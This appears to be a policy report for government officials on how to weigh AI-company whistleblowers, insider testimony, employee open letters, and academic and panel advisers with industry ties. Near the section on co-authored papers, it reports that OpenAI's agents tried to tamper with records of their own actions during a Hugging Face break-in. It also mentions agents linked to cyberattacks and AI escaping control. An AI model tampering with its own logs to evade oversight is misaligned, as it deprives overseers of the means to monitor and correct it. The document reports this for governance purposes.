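In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them stayed anonymous, according to The Hill. The signatories asked companies to stop banning criticism related to risk, to let staff report concerns anonymously to boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect reports of illegal conduct, while many of the dangers they feared were not yet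 illegal.

Legislators have since filled part of this gap.

| Law | Whom it protects | Whom they may tell | What they may report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Defend Trade Secrets Act | Anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence | Government officials or a lawyer | Suspected violations of law | In force since 2016 |
| US Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of listed companies | Federal agencies, Congress or a supervisor | Suspected fraud against shareholders, among other offences | In force since 2002; covers Anthropic now that it is listed |
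| California's SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with power to act | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | Current and former employees and contractors | Federal agencies, Congress or a supervisor | Illegal conduct, weak security that could let someone steal a model, or failure to deal with a substantial danger | A bill from May 2025, which lapses if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027 |
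| EU Whistleblower Directive | Staff, former staff, contractors and shareholders | The company, the authorities and in some cases the public | Breaches of the AI Act | Covers the AI Act since August 2026 |

The American laws in the table do not protect a researcher who goes to a newspaper or takes a concern to a private evaluator such as METR. The European directive protects people who go public if the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent, but it gives little protection to a researcher working in San Francisco.

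SB 53's whistleblower protections also leave out much of the staff. They cover employees whose job is to manage safety risks, which may not include an engineer who notices something alarming while training a model. An older California law protects any employee who reports suspected illegal conduct to the authorities, but, as the letter's signatories noted, many of the risks that concern them are not yet regulated.

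### The insiders' hearing of 2024

On 17 September 2024 Blumenthal's Senate subcommittee questioned four people who had left AI companies. Toner had left OpenAI's board in November 2023, when Altman returned after the board had dismissed him. William Saunders had resigned as a researcher at OpenAI in February 2024. The others were Margaret Mitchell, whom Google dismissed in 2021, and David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta.

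Saunders told the senators that OpenAI's new model, o1, could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI had published the same finding in the model's system card five days earlier, so the senators could have learned it without his testimony.

Saunders also said that for long periods security flaws would have let him and hundreds of other engineers steal OpenAI's most advanced models, including GPT-4. This is the sort of thing only an insider would know. The *New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages in early 2023, which suggests that the company's security was weak. But the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, and only the company's security records could confirm what Saunders said.

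His third claim was that a company could plausibly build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at most work, in as little as three years. Officials will be able to check this forecast in September 2027 if they can agree on a definition. It hardly contradicted his former employer, whose executives were making similar forecasts. Toner said that outsiders underestimated how seriously the companies took the goal of building such systems, which is why the senators should have paid attention to both his forecast and the executives' forecasts.

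Both witnesses asked for legal protection for whistleblowers. California enacted some a year later, but Congress has not.

### Under oath in Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company, Altman and Brockman in 2024 for turning a charity into a business. In April 2025 twelve former employees, including Saunders and Kokotajlo, filed a brief in the case. They argued that non-profit control was essential to OpenAI's mission, and that the company had used the promise of it to recruit them. In a supporting declaration, Todor Markov, who was by then working for Anthropic, accused Altman of lying to staff about his part in the exit agreements.

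A month after the brief, OpenAI gave up a plan that would have ended the non-profit's control of the business. It had been negotiating with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have blocked the plan, so the former employees may have had little influence on the decision.

At the trial in spring 2026, the jury heard from people who had been much closer to Altman. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said in recorded testimony that he told people contradictory things and was at times deceptive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026).

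Murati now runs Thinking Machines Lab, which competes with OpenAI, and she was helping the case of Musk, who owns another competitor. But she gave a specific account under penalty of perjury, and written messages could prove her wrong.

Tasha McCauley, a former director, told the jury the same story about the safety board, but she was not part of the conversation. Much of what the board knew about Altman came from a long memo by Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who testified in 2025 that most of the screenshots in it came from Murati. In Goldman's terms, McCauley's agreement added little, except as evidence that the directors had found Murati believable. McCauley did have direct experience of how Altman treated the board. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

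Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, testified about the loss of the company's two teams for long-term safety, one of which was her own. Asked about money under cross-examination, she accepted that OpenAI needed vast computing power to develop commercial products but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". She had less expertise on that question than on what happened to her team.

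Two of Campbell's answers helped OpenAI. According to SarkariForms' *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a repost of a Business Insider report, she said that Musk's own AI company probably had a worse approach to safety. She also admitted signing the staff letter that called for Altman's return in November 2023. She said she signed because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she trusted less. Almost all of OpenAI's employees signed the letter, and outsiders took it as a vote of confidence in Altman, but Campbell's explanation shows that at least one employee signed for a different reason.

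On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury therefore did not decide whether these witnesses were right. The trial still made details of the company's internal disputes public, according to AM 870 The Answer's *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (2026). Officials can use that record, but they should not treat the outcome as evidence for or against the insiders' honesty.

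### Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that people at OpenAI had not fully grasped the stakes, while people at Anthropic understood them but believed they had to win the AI race because nobody else would act responsibly.

Coxon gave up more than most people who leave. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, but not what they were worth. They would have vested in early November, shortly before the company's listing. He still held shares in OpenAI, which would probably fall in value if governments adopted the temporary ban on improving AI models that he suggested. His warning therefore went against his financial interests. His posts drew more than 115 million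 views, but he could hardly have expected that when he resigned.

His inside knowledge was narrower than many readers assumed. He had spent about three years at the two companies together, only four months of it at Anthropic, though the headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) wrongly put his time at Anthropic at three years. He worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, and not on safety tests. In the interview with Mills he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he worried that it would: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." This is much milder than saying that neither company was acting responsibly, and officials who read only his posts would have missed the difference.

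Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, according to NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*. He added that present models posed little risk, that Anthropic was trying its best, and that it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Anthropic said it was taking steps to put safety before speed when the two conflicted, as quoted in Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

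Hubinger's reply was more useful to officials than Coxon's resignation. Coxon had claimed that lab staff feared human extinction in private and toned it down in the press, and a senior employee with shares in the company then confirmed the fear in his own name. Whether Anthropic should continue despite that fear remained in dispute, and Coxon's months at the company gave him no special authority on that question.

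He also told the *Wall Street Journal* that things could be "out of control" by the end of 2027, according to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

### Warnings and dismissals at OpenAI

Staff also warn their employers in private. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) describes emails in which OpenAI employees worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. OpenAI's own account of the summer's incidents supports their concern. The company took about a week to connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, and up to eight weeks to record the break-in at the Australian Medicare portal. With good monitoring, it would have noticed both much sooner.

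OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, after they had worked with METR. The researchers warned that the dismissals could discourage colleagues from raising concerns or working with independent experts, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026).

OpenAI may be right that they mishandled sensitive information, and two of them may be right that it objected to their contact with outside evaluators, since a message to an evaluator can contain confidential material. To judge between the two accounts, an investigator would need to read the messages and find out how OpenAI had treated staff who leaked information that made it look good. A similar dispute followed Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024. OpenAI accused him of leaking, but he said he had shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers and that the company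 resented a memo he sent to the board about weak security.

The three researchers probably belonged to the group of employees that SB 53 protects, because they worked on safety. But the law would not cover what they told METR, because METR is a private organisation. They would have a better claim if they could show that OpenAI had punished them for raising concerns with their own managers.

### Pacing the Frontier

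In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon speed up its own development beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of development.

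The signatories included Amodei, several other Anthropic founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, although the news coverage presented the statement as staff calling for a slowdown. Anthropic endorsed the statement and OpenAI agreed with its aim. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. In June, a month before the statement, Anthropic had called for a coordinated way of pausing AI development, so Anthropic employees who signed were agreeing with their employer.

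akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on 28 July, when it had 1,134 names. Anthropic's staff made up 533 of them and OpenAI's 330. The 191 from Google and 62 from Meta are better evidence of independent opinion, because their employers had not endorsed the statement. Meta declined to comment on it, according to Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. Even with such senior support, 267 people signed anonymously.

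The mild wording also made the letter easy to sign. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories asked governments to prepare the means of slowing AI down, not to slow it down now, and did not spell out the worst dangers. He thinks this was wise because it attracted more people. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction, complained that the wording let readers think of security breaches while signatories thought of human extinction. On either view, a signature reveals little about how worried the person was. Coxon signed the letter and had resigned within six weeks.

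Most employees did not sign. A count that Mowshowitz reproduces, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, puts the signatories at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The other 90% of Anthropic's staff were not necessarily unconcerned. Suppose that half the staff were seriously worried, and that 18% of the worried signed compared with 2% of the rest. About 10% of all staff would then have signed, as they did, and 46% of those who had not signed would still be worried. Not signing takes no effort, and people do not sign for many reasons, including being too busy to read a petition.

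Earlier in 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a different letter urging limits on military uses of AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that their employers were said to be negotiating with the US Department of War for the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. Because the signatories opposed something their companies apparently wanted, their letter is better evidence of conviction, although it concerned a moral choice more than a technical fact.

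### Which claims held up

Some insider claims have since met other evidence.

| Claim | What later evidence showed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI could cancel the vested equity of leavers who would not sign (Kokotajlo, 2024) | OpenAI's documents confirmed it, and the company dropped the terms |
| OpenAI's safety team was short of computing power (Leike, 2024) | *Fortune* reported, citing several people, that the team never received the 20% share OpenAI had promised it |
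| Hundreds of engineers could have stolen GPT-4 (Saunders, 2024) | Unconfirmed; the records are OpenAI's |
| Altman misreported legal advice on a safety review (Murati, 2026) | Sworn testimony, on which the court never ruled |
| OpenAI did not monitor new models properly in testing (staff emails) | OpenAI's own dates for two break-ins support it |
| Lab staff privately fear extinction (Coxon, 2026) | Hubinger confirmed it for himself and, he said, his colleagues |
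| Neither company is acting responsibly (Coxon, 2026) | Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety |

The insiders were most reliable when they described specific things their companies had done, and none of those claims has turned out to be false. This record somewhat overstates their reliability, because journalists follow up the claims that look most promising, and a company that could refute an accusation with internal records may prefer to keep those records private. No document can yet settle the insiders' sweeping judgements and forecasts.

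An official who hears from a dissenting researcher can ask what the researcher saw directly, when, who else saw it and which document would show it. The official can then request that document from the company, so the researcher need not hand over anything confidential. If the company refuses to produce a record that it does not deny having, the refusal is some evidence for the researcher's account.

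## Academic advisers with industry ties

Officials who want an expert with no stake in an AI company usually look in universities. Many of the professors they find work part-time for such a company, own part of one, or rely on one for money or computing power. Such ties can lead to what Wei and colleagues call academic capture.

### What ties professors to companies

The ties vary in strength and in how easily an outsider can discover them:

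- Joint posts. Some professors draw a company salary while publishing under their university's name. Under the definition in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), a joint post is always a conflict of interest.
- Start-up shares. A professor who co-founds a company may gain far more from its success than from a salary, and outsiders seldom learn the size of the stake.
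- Grants and sponsorship. Birhane and colleagues describe company-funded doctorates, joint grant programmes and sponsorship of the main conferences on the harms of AI. One of these conferences, FAccT, published their own paper.
- Computing and access. Few universities can afford to train a large model, so academics use credits or models that companies provide. Many companies' terms of service also forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, which safety research often requires.
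- Past and future jobs. A professor may have left a company recently, hope to join one, or have students who want to work there.

Companies now hire most people with new AI doctorates. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023) that industry's share of new AI doctorates rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. Over roughly the same period, the share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry co-author rose from 22% to 38%. Industry's share of doctorates remained high in 2022, when 70.7% of new AI doctorates in North America went to industry and 20% to universities, according to Stanford University's AI Index for 2024.

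Companies build most of the important AI models, though universities still write many of the papers. The AI Index for 2025 credited industry with nearly 90% of notable models in 2024, up from 60% the year before. A professor who advises a government on the newest models is therefore usually describing a company's products.

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, examined the industry ties of computer science professors at four North American universities. It found that a large majority had at some point taken money from a big technology company or worked for one. This measure is crude because it counts one old award the same as a current salary.

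Readers often cannot see these ties. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) examined a neighbouring field and found that half of the prominent papers had discernible links to industry, but only one in five mentioned any. If all the papers that mentioned links were in the half that had them, about 60% of the papers with links did not mention them. The researchers could not tell whether the links changed what scientists studied or whether companies chose scientists who already shared their priorities.

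### A policy paper that listed only universities

In *A Path for Science‑ and Evidence‑based AI Policy* (2024), Bommasani, Arora and colleagues asked governments to base AI rules on scientific evidence. They warned in the Stanford RegLab text that significant legislation could do more harm than good if lawmakers did not clearly understand the risks.

The seventeen authors gave their academic affiliations, but Casper and colleagues found that five also had ties to companies that AI rules might affect. Joelle Pineau was a vice-president of AI research at Meta. The other four had co-founded companies: Fei-Fei Li (World Labs), Percy Liang (Together AI), Ion Stoica (Databricks and Anyscale) and Gaël Varoquaux (the French start-up :probabl.). In October 2024 the group added a note saying that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but did not name the authors or the companies.

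In July 2025 the seventeen and three new co-authors published a longer version of the article in a journal, with a fuller disclosure of their outside roles. Eight of the twenty had company ties. They were Li, Liang and Stoica; Sanjeev Arora, who worked part-time for Meta; Yejin Choi, a consultant to Nvidia; Sanmi Koyejo and Dawn Song, who were both at the AI security start-up Virtue AI; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who sat on the board of Inflection AI and had not signed the first version. The disclosure had no entry for Varoquaux, or for Pineau, who had left Meta by then. If Arora, Choi, Koyejo and Song already had company ties in 2024, nine of the original seventeen authors had them, not five as Casper and colleagues counted.

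The longer version also partly answered the criticism. It cited Casper and colleagues and acknowledged that the tobacco industry had used uncertainty to hold back regulation. It also recommended that governments require AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices, which might have been inconvenient for several of the authors' companies.

Nobody has shown that the ties shaped the argument. Arvind Narayanan, a co-author with no listed company tie, makes a similar case against acting on speculative estimates of risk in his book *AI Snake Oil*. But a legislator reading the article in 2024 might have given less weight to its call for more evidence after learning that one author was a Meta executive, especially since Meta was opposing California's SB 1047 that year.

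Two of the authors have since joined Meta. Song became a vice-president of AI research there in June 2026, as Chow (2026) reports in *Meta’s new AI research chief says agents are next big real-world milestone*. According to the Chinese technology site 机器之心, in *计算机安全第一人宋晓冬，加入Meta*, Koyejo and other Virtue AI staff went with her, and Song is still a professor at Berkeley. No disclosure form could have listed these jobs in 2024, but a form could ask whether an adviser is discussing a job with a company that the advice would affect.

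### A policy paper that listed its authors' interests

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) give a much more informative disclosure in *AI Security Priorities*. They consulted more than 20 people from industry, government and civil society, who ranked possible measures for protecting AI systems by importance and cost-effectiveness. RAND, an American policy research institute, reviewed the paper.

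Three of the twelve authors work for Irregular, which tests the security of AI models for frontier developers and governments. Two of the three co-founded the company and own shares in it. A fourth author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. The disclosure statement lists the recommendations that could expand each company's market. It also says Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop that produced the rankings.

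Readers can use the statement to check the results. Five of the ten measures ranked most important match one of the two companies' businesses:

| Rank in importance | Measure | Company that could gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Permission systems for AI agents | Watertight AI |
| 6 | Public-private partnerships on AI security | Irregular |
| 7 | Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems | Irregular |
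| 9 | Mathematical proofs that a system cannot do certain harmful things | Watertight AI |
| 10 | A framework for managing the risks of AI agents | Watertight AI |

Standards for red-teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses, ranked second in cost-effectiveness, and Irregular sells red-teaming. The overlap may be innocent, because people tend to start companies where they see a need, and outside experts supplied the rankings. But some of the people who helped shape the priorities came from frontier labs, which buy Irregular's services.

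RAND chose reviewers with no financial interest in organisations that the recommendations could affect and gave them the full disclosure statement. It asked them whether the method could have favoured the authors with conflicts of interest and whether the evidence supported the recommendations.

The evidence that such information sharpens reviewers' scrutiny is weaker than Gekker and colleagues suggest. In a randomised trial at a medical journal, published in 2019, Leslie John and colleagues found that showing reviewers the authors' declarations of interest made no significant difference to their ratings of the papers. RAND's questions may work better, because reviewers have to look for bias and report on it. A government that commissions a similar paper could ask to see the reviewers' answers.

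Disclosure also depends on what the authors consider relevant. The statement does not cover Palo Alto Networks, a large security company that employs another author, although the title page gives her affiliation.

### When lab scientists and professors write together

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) warns governments about such an explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors so fast that years of progress take months or less. The 22 researchers who wrote it include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known academics in the field, as well as OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz.

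Co-authorship adds independence if the academics have checked what the companies say. In this paper, that varies from claim to claim.

The forecast depends partly on a quantity called r, which compares the growth of the AI research workforce with the growing difficulty of new discoveries. Once AI has taken over all the research, progress slows down if r is below 1, continues at the same rate if r is exactly 1, and accelerates if r is above 1. Ho and Whitfill had used historical data to estimate r at between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. At those levels, and with no other bottleneck, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. Chan and colleagues admit that the data are limited and the model is simplified, but outsiders can challenge this estimate without a company's permission.

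Most evidence of how much research AI already does comes from the AI companies. For example, the paper cites Anthropic's figures that AI wrote more than 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026 and completed 26% of its research and development work in August with only high-level supervision. Clark co-wrote the source for the first figure. Having academic co-authors doesn't make these figures more reliable unless those academics have seen the underlying records, and the paper doesn't say they have.

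A shortage of computing power could also prevent an intelligence explosion. The limited evidence suggests that it would if the computing power that experiments need grows in proportion to the size of the largest models. Chan and colleagues say nobody has enough data to know whether it does. OpenAI and Anthropic run such experiments constantly and presumably have some of the missing data. Scientists from both companies signed the paper, but it still had to call for this evidence.

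The academics formed their views before working with their new co-authors. Seven of the 22, including Hinton and Bengio, had already signed a 2024 paper warning that AI could escape human control. Their agreement is therefore sincere, but an official who has already taken their views into account should not count them again as new evidence.

Officials learn something new from the company scientists' signatures, because the paper criticises their employers' products. It says that recent AI systems have become harder to oversee, and that OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with the records of their own actions during the Hugging Face break-in. It asks governments to consider compulsory reporting, external supervisors within the companies and limits on how fast models improve. However, Pachocki, Clark and Horvitz signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο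 πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), so their companies remain free to oppose these measures.

The author list also makes the group look more academic than it is. Four of the 22 list a company, including Anton Korinek, who lists both the University of Virginia and Anthropic. Song is listed only as a Berkeley professor, though the Korean journalist 정 (2026) identified her as a Meta vice-president in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*. Jeff Clune is listed under the University of British Columbia and the Vector Institute, but he also co-founded Recursive, according to *Recursive Superintelligence*, a page by GV, one of its investors. Recursive plans to build AI that improves itself and has raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*. Neither the main text nor the acknowledgements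 mentions these roles.

A paper in which famous scientists say that self-improving AI may arrive soon helps Clune's company, which is raising money to build it, but the paper's proposed limits would restrict the company's main activity. Officials who knew this could give Clune's support for the limits more weight than his support for the forecast.

An author list also leaves out people who disagree. HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* notes that Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not take part. Officials who want to know how contested the forecast is should ask researchers like him.

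### Who would be left

The main argument against excluding advisers with industry ties is that few people who know the subject would remain. How many would remain depends on what counts as a tie. If officials exclude only people with a current company job, consultancy or founder's stake, 16 of the intelligence explosion paper's 22 authors remain, including Hinton and Bengio, as do eight of the "evidence-based" article's original 17. If officials exclude everyone who has ever taken money from a technology company, the Abdallas' count suggests that few computer scientists would remain.

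Even the narrower rule has a drawback, because it removes people with recent experience of building large models. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) acknowledges that collaboration can give academics data they could not otherwise get. Cooper and Golec found that average expertise on the FDA's committees fell sharply when Congress in effect barred drug experts with conflicts of interest.

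Other remedies allow governments to keep more of the experts:

| Remedy | Where it helps | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Ties that readers would otherwise never discover | Declaring an interest can make advice more biased, and future jobs are unknown |
| Recusal | Questions about one company or model | General AI rules, which affect every company |
| Limits on shares | Advisers who can sell their shares | Founders, salaries and grants |
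| Public computing | Researchers who depend on company credits | Access to unreleased models |

Under existing US rules, a federal employee, including a temporary adviser, may work on general policy while owning up to $25,000 of shares in any one affected company and $50,000 in all of them, but only if the shares are publicly traded. An adviser with a stake in a private start-up normally has to sell it, stay out of the discussion or obtain a waiver. Many professors' largest stakes are in private start-ups, so this rule would affect them more than it affects someone who owns a few Microsoft shares.

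Public computing takes longest to arrange, but it is the only one of these remedies that makes academics less dependent on companies. So far it is small, and companies pay for some of it. The US government began its pilot of a National AI Research Resource in 2024 with $30 million in support from Nvidia and $20 million in computing credits from Microsoft. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which opened fully in 2025, has about 5,400 Nvidia chips, while the largest developers use hundreds of thousands. Academics can use such machines to study open models and test some of the companies' claims about how AI improves, but not to build rivals to the newest models.

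Governments could require disclosure immediately because it takes little effort. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* suggests that journals should ask authors about their interests several times during publication, audit old papers and retract those whose authors hid a conflict. Governments could ask every academic adviser the same questions about pay, shares, grants, computing credits, recent employers and discussions about future jobs. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* recommends that researchers without ties say so specifically, for example that no company in the field has funded, employed or collaborated with them. If advisers did this, officials could tell an independent expert from one who left the form blank.

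## Company scientists in international assessments of AI

Governments also take advice from international assessments, in which a large group of scientists reviews the research on a subject and summarizes the findings. No single adviser controls the result, so one person's undisclosed shares matter less than in a private briefing. Company scientists can still influence an assessment, and officials who rely on it need to know how.

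### How research becomes a statement that governments accept

The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Bommasani (2025) outlines its procedure in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*. Governments and accredited organisations nominate experts, and a bureau of scientists picks the authors for their expertise and for a balance of regions, genders and disciplines. The authors meet repeatedly and try to reach agreement through debate. Where they can't, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms tied to probabilities, such as "very likely" for a probability of at least 90%.

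Outside experts and governments comment on the drafts. Finally, government delegates approve the summary line by line, which makes it hard for them to dispute the findings later but also gives them a chance to weaken the wording.

A company scientist can enter this process at four stages:

- Nomination. A government can put forward someone who works for a national company.
- Authorship. Authors decide which studies count and how firmly to state a conclusion.
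- Review. Reviewers can object to a sentence, and an author short of time may soften it.
- Data. Authors can assess only the research that exists, and companies produce much of the research on the newest AI models.

Company researchers also helped to shape the institutions themselves. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed an intergovernmental Commission on Frontier AI. Five of its eleven authors worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, one of them as a contractor. James Manyika, a senior Google executive, later co-chaired the advisory body that recommended a United Nations scientific panel on AI, and Mira Murati, then at OpenAI, served on that body. Governments made the final decision to create the panel.

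### Who writes and who reviews

The International AI Safety Report began with the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where governments agreed to support a shared assessment of general-purpose AI. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead it. Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), Bengio chooses the writers and makes the final decisions on the text. Governments nominate an advisory panel that comments on drafts but cannot block them. Members who disagree can have their view printed in the report, as Ireland's nominee did in 2024, when he objected that the language was too bleak.

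The published lists show how many people and organisations from companies took part in the Safety Report and the UN panel.

| Group | Total | From companies |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Report 2025, writers | 30 | None from an AI developer |
| Safety Report 2026, writers | 33 | None from an AI developer |
| Safety Report, government nominees in July 2025 | 31 | 2 |
| Safety Report 2025, reviewing organisations | 33 | 14 |
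| Safety Report 2026, reviewing organisations | 48 | 18 |
| UN panel, members | 40 | 7 |

The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* lists two people from companies among the government nominees. They came from Sony and LobsterTel, neither of which is a frontier AI developer.

Frontier developers instead take part as reviewers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta reviewed both editions of the *International AI Safety Report*, and OpenAI joined them for the second. They see a consolidated draft, as do civil society groups and the government nominees, and the writers take up comments "where appropriate" (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report names the reviewing companies but prints neither their comments nor the writers' replies, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company's comments changed the text. The IPCC publishes both, including the roughly 78,000 comments on its 2021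 report on climate science and the reply to each one.

The lists also understate the ties to industry. Under the principles, contributors' interests should be transparent, but the lists give only names and affiliations. Bengio (2025), *International AI Safety Report*, lists the senior advisers Percy Liang and Gaël Varoquaux only under their academic posts, as the 2024 policy paper did, and omits the start-ups they co-founded. It does note that another adviser, Pascale Fung, contributed before she took a job at Meta. The 2026 edition thanks dozens of informal reviewers without naming their employers. Two of these reviewers, Manyika and Allan Dafoe, work for Google. The edition also lists NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry, under civil society.

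The principles contain no rule about when a contributor should step aside. They were due for review before each new report, but the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) page, updated in July 2025, still showed the original version.

### The UN panel and the EU panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. More than 2,600 people applied. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, the Secretary-General proposed 40, and the Assembly appointed them to three-year terms in February 2026.

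The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists seven members whose main job, or one of their main jobs, is at a company. They work for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce, the Russian bank Sberbank, the Spanish firm Multiverse Computing and CoastGIS, whose chief executive sits on the panel. Four more members founded or co-founded technology businesses. One of them, Jian Wang, founded Alibaba Cloud and now directs a Chinese laboratory. Nobody on the panel works for OpenAI or Anthropic.

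The panel may have no more than two members of any nationality, but the rule does not limit how many work for one country's companies. Both American members are professors, while four members from France, Germany, Ethiopia and Italy work for American companies.

Members of the UN's scientific panel on AI serve in a personal capacity and must disclose to the UN any interest that could create a conflict, according to the UN's *FAQ*. In July 2026, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues complained in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had published no declarations by individual members. It had named its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts they gave. Tucker and colleagues stress that these omissions are not evidence of capture. Dignum sat on the advisory body that proposed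 the panel.

A US official criticised the "nontransparent way" the panel was chosen, the Inquirer reported. Ukraine complained that the Russian nominee, Andrei Neznamov, had a potential conflict of interest because he was managing a leading state-owned bank, according to the United Nations record of the vote. That overstates his job, since he runs work on "human-centric AI" at the bank, Sberbank. Published declarations of interest would still have let other governments judge the complaint.

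The panel's first report, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), appeared in July, in time for a meeting of governments in Geneva. It represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues object that this hides the disagreements the panel is supposed to document. Officials also cannot tell from the report whether members from companies disagreed with the others on a particular question.

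At least five members of the UN panel also worked on the Safety Report. Bengio leads the Safety Report and co-chairs the panel, Hoda Heidari helped to write the 2025 edition, and three others advised on it. Officials should therefore not treat the panel's report and the Safety Report as independent.

Of the three bodies, the European Union's scientific panel of experts has the strictest rules. Article 68 of the AI Act requires its members to make their declarations of interest public and to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, so none should be AI company employees. The panel can have up to 60 members, and its job is closer to enforcement than to reviewing literature. It can send the EU's AI Office a "qualified alert" that a model poses a concrete risk across Europe, and it can ask the European Commission to demand information from a developer.

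### Two ways to treat a conflicted expert

The UN and EU panels resemble an older body, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has dealt with industry scientists for decades and admits them as authors. The IPCC adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in 2011, after an outside review of its procedures. Authors declare their interests in confidence, and a committee decides whether a conflict can be resolved. The IPCC can keep an author with an unresolved conflict if that person makes a unique contribution and it can manage the conflict.

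The IPCC's policy separates conflict of interest from bias. A strong opinion from which a scientist gains nothing is bias, not a conflict, and the IPCC deals with it by choosing authors with different views. This distinction is useful for AI assessments too. Tucker and colleagues note that the UN report's emphasis on catastrophic risk matches the research interests of some prominent members. Under the IPCC's definition that is bias, and the remedy is to choose authors with a wider range of views.

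The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, convenes working groups to decide whether substances can cause cancer. It does not let anyone with a real or apparent conflict of interest join these groups. If a group needs such an expert's knowledge, the expert can attend as an "invited specialist", who may answer questions but may not write about the cancer evidence or take part in the decision. Companies can send observers, who must not try to influence the group. IARC publishes the interests that participants declare.

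| Body | Can an AI or industry employee be an author or member? | Who sees the declarations |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Yes, if a committee accepts the declaration | The IPCC |
| IARC | No, only an invited specialist or observer | The public |
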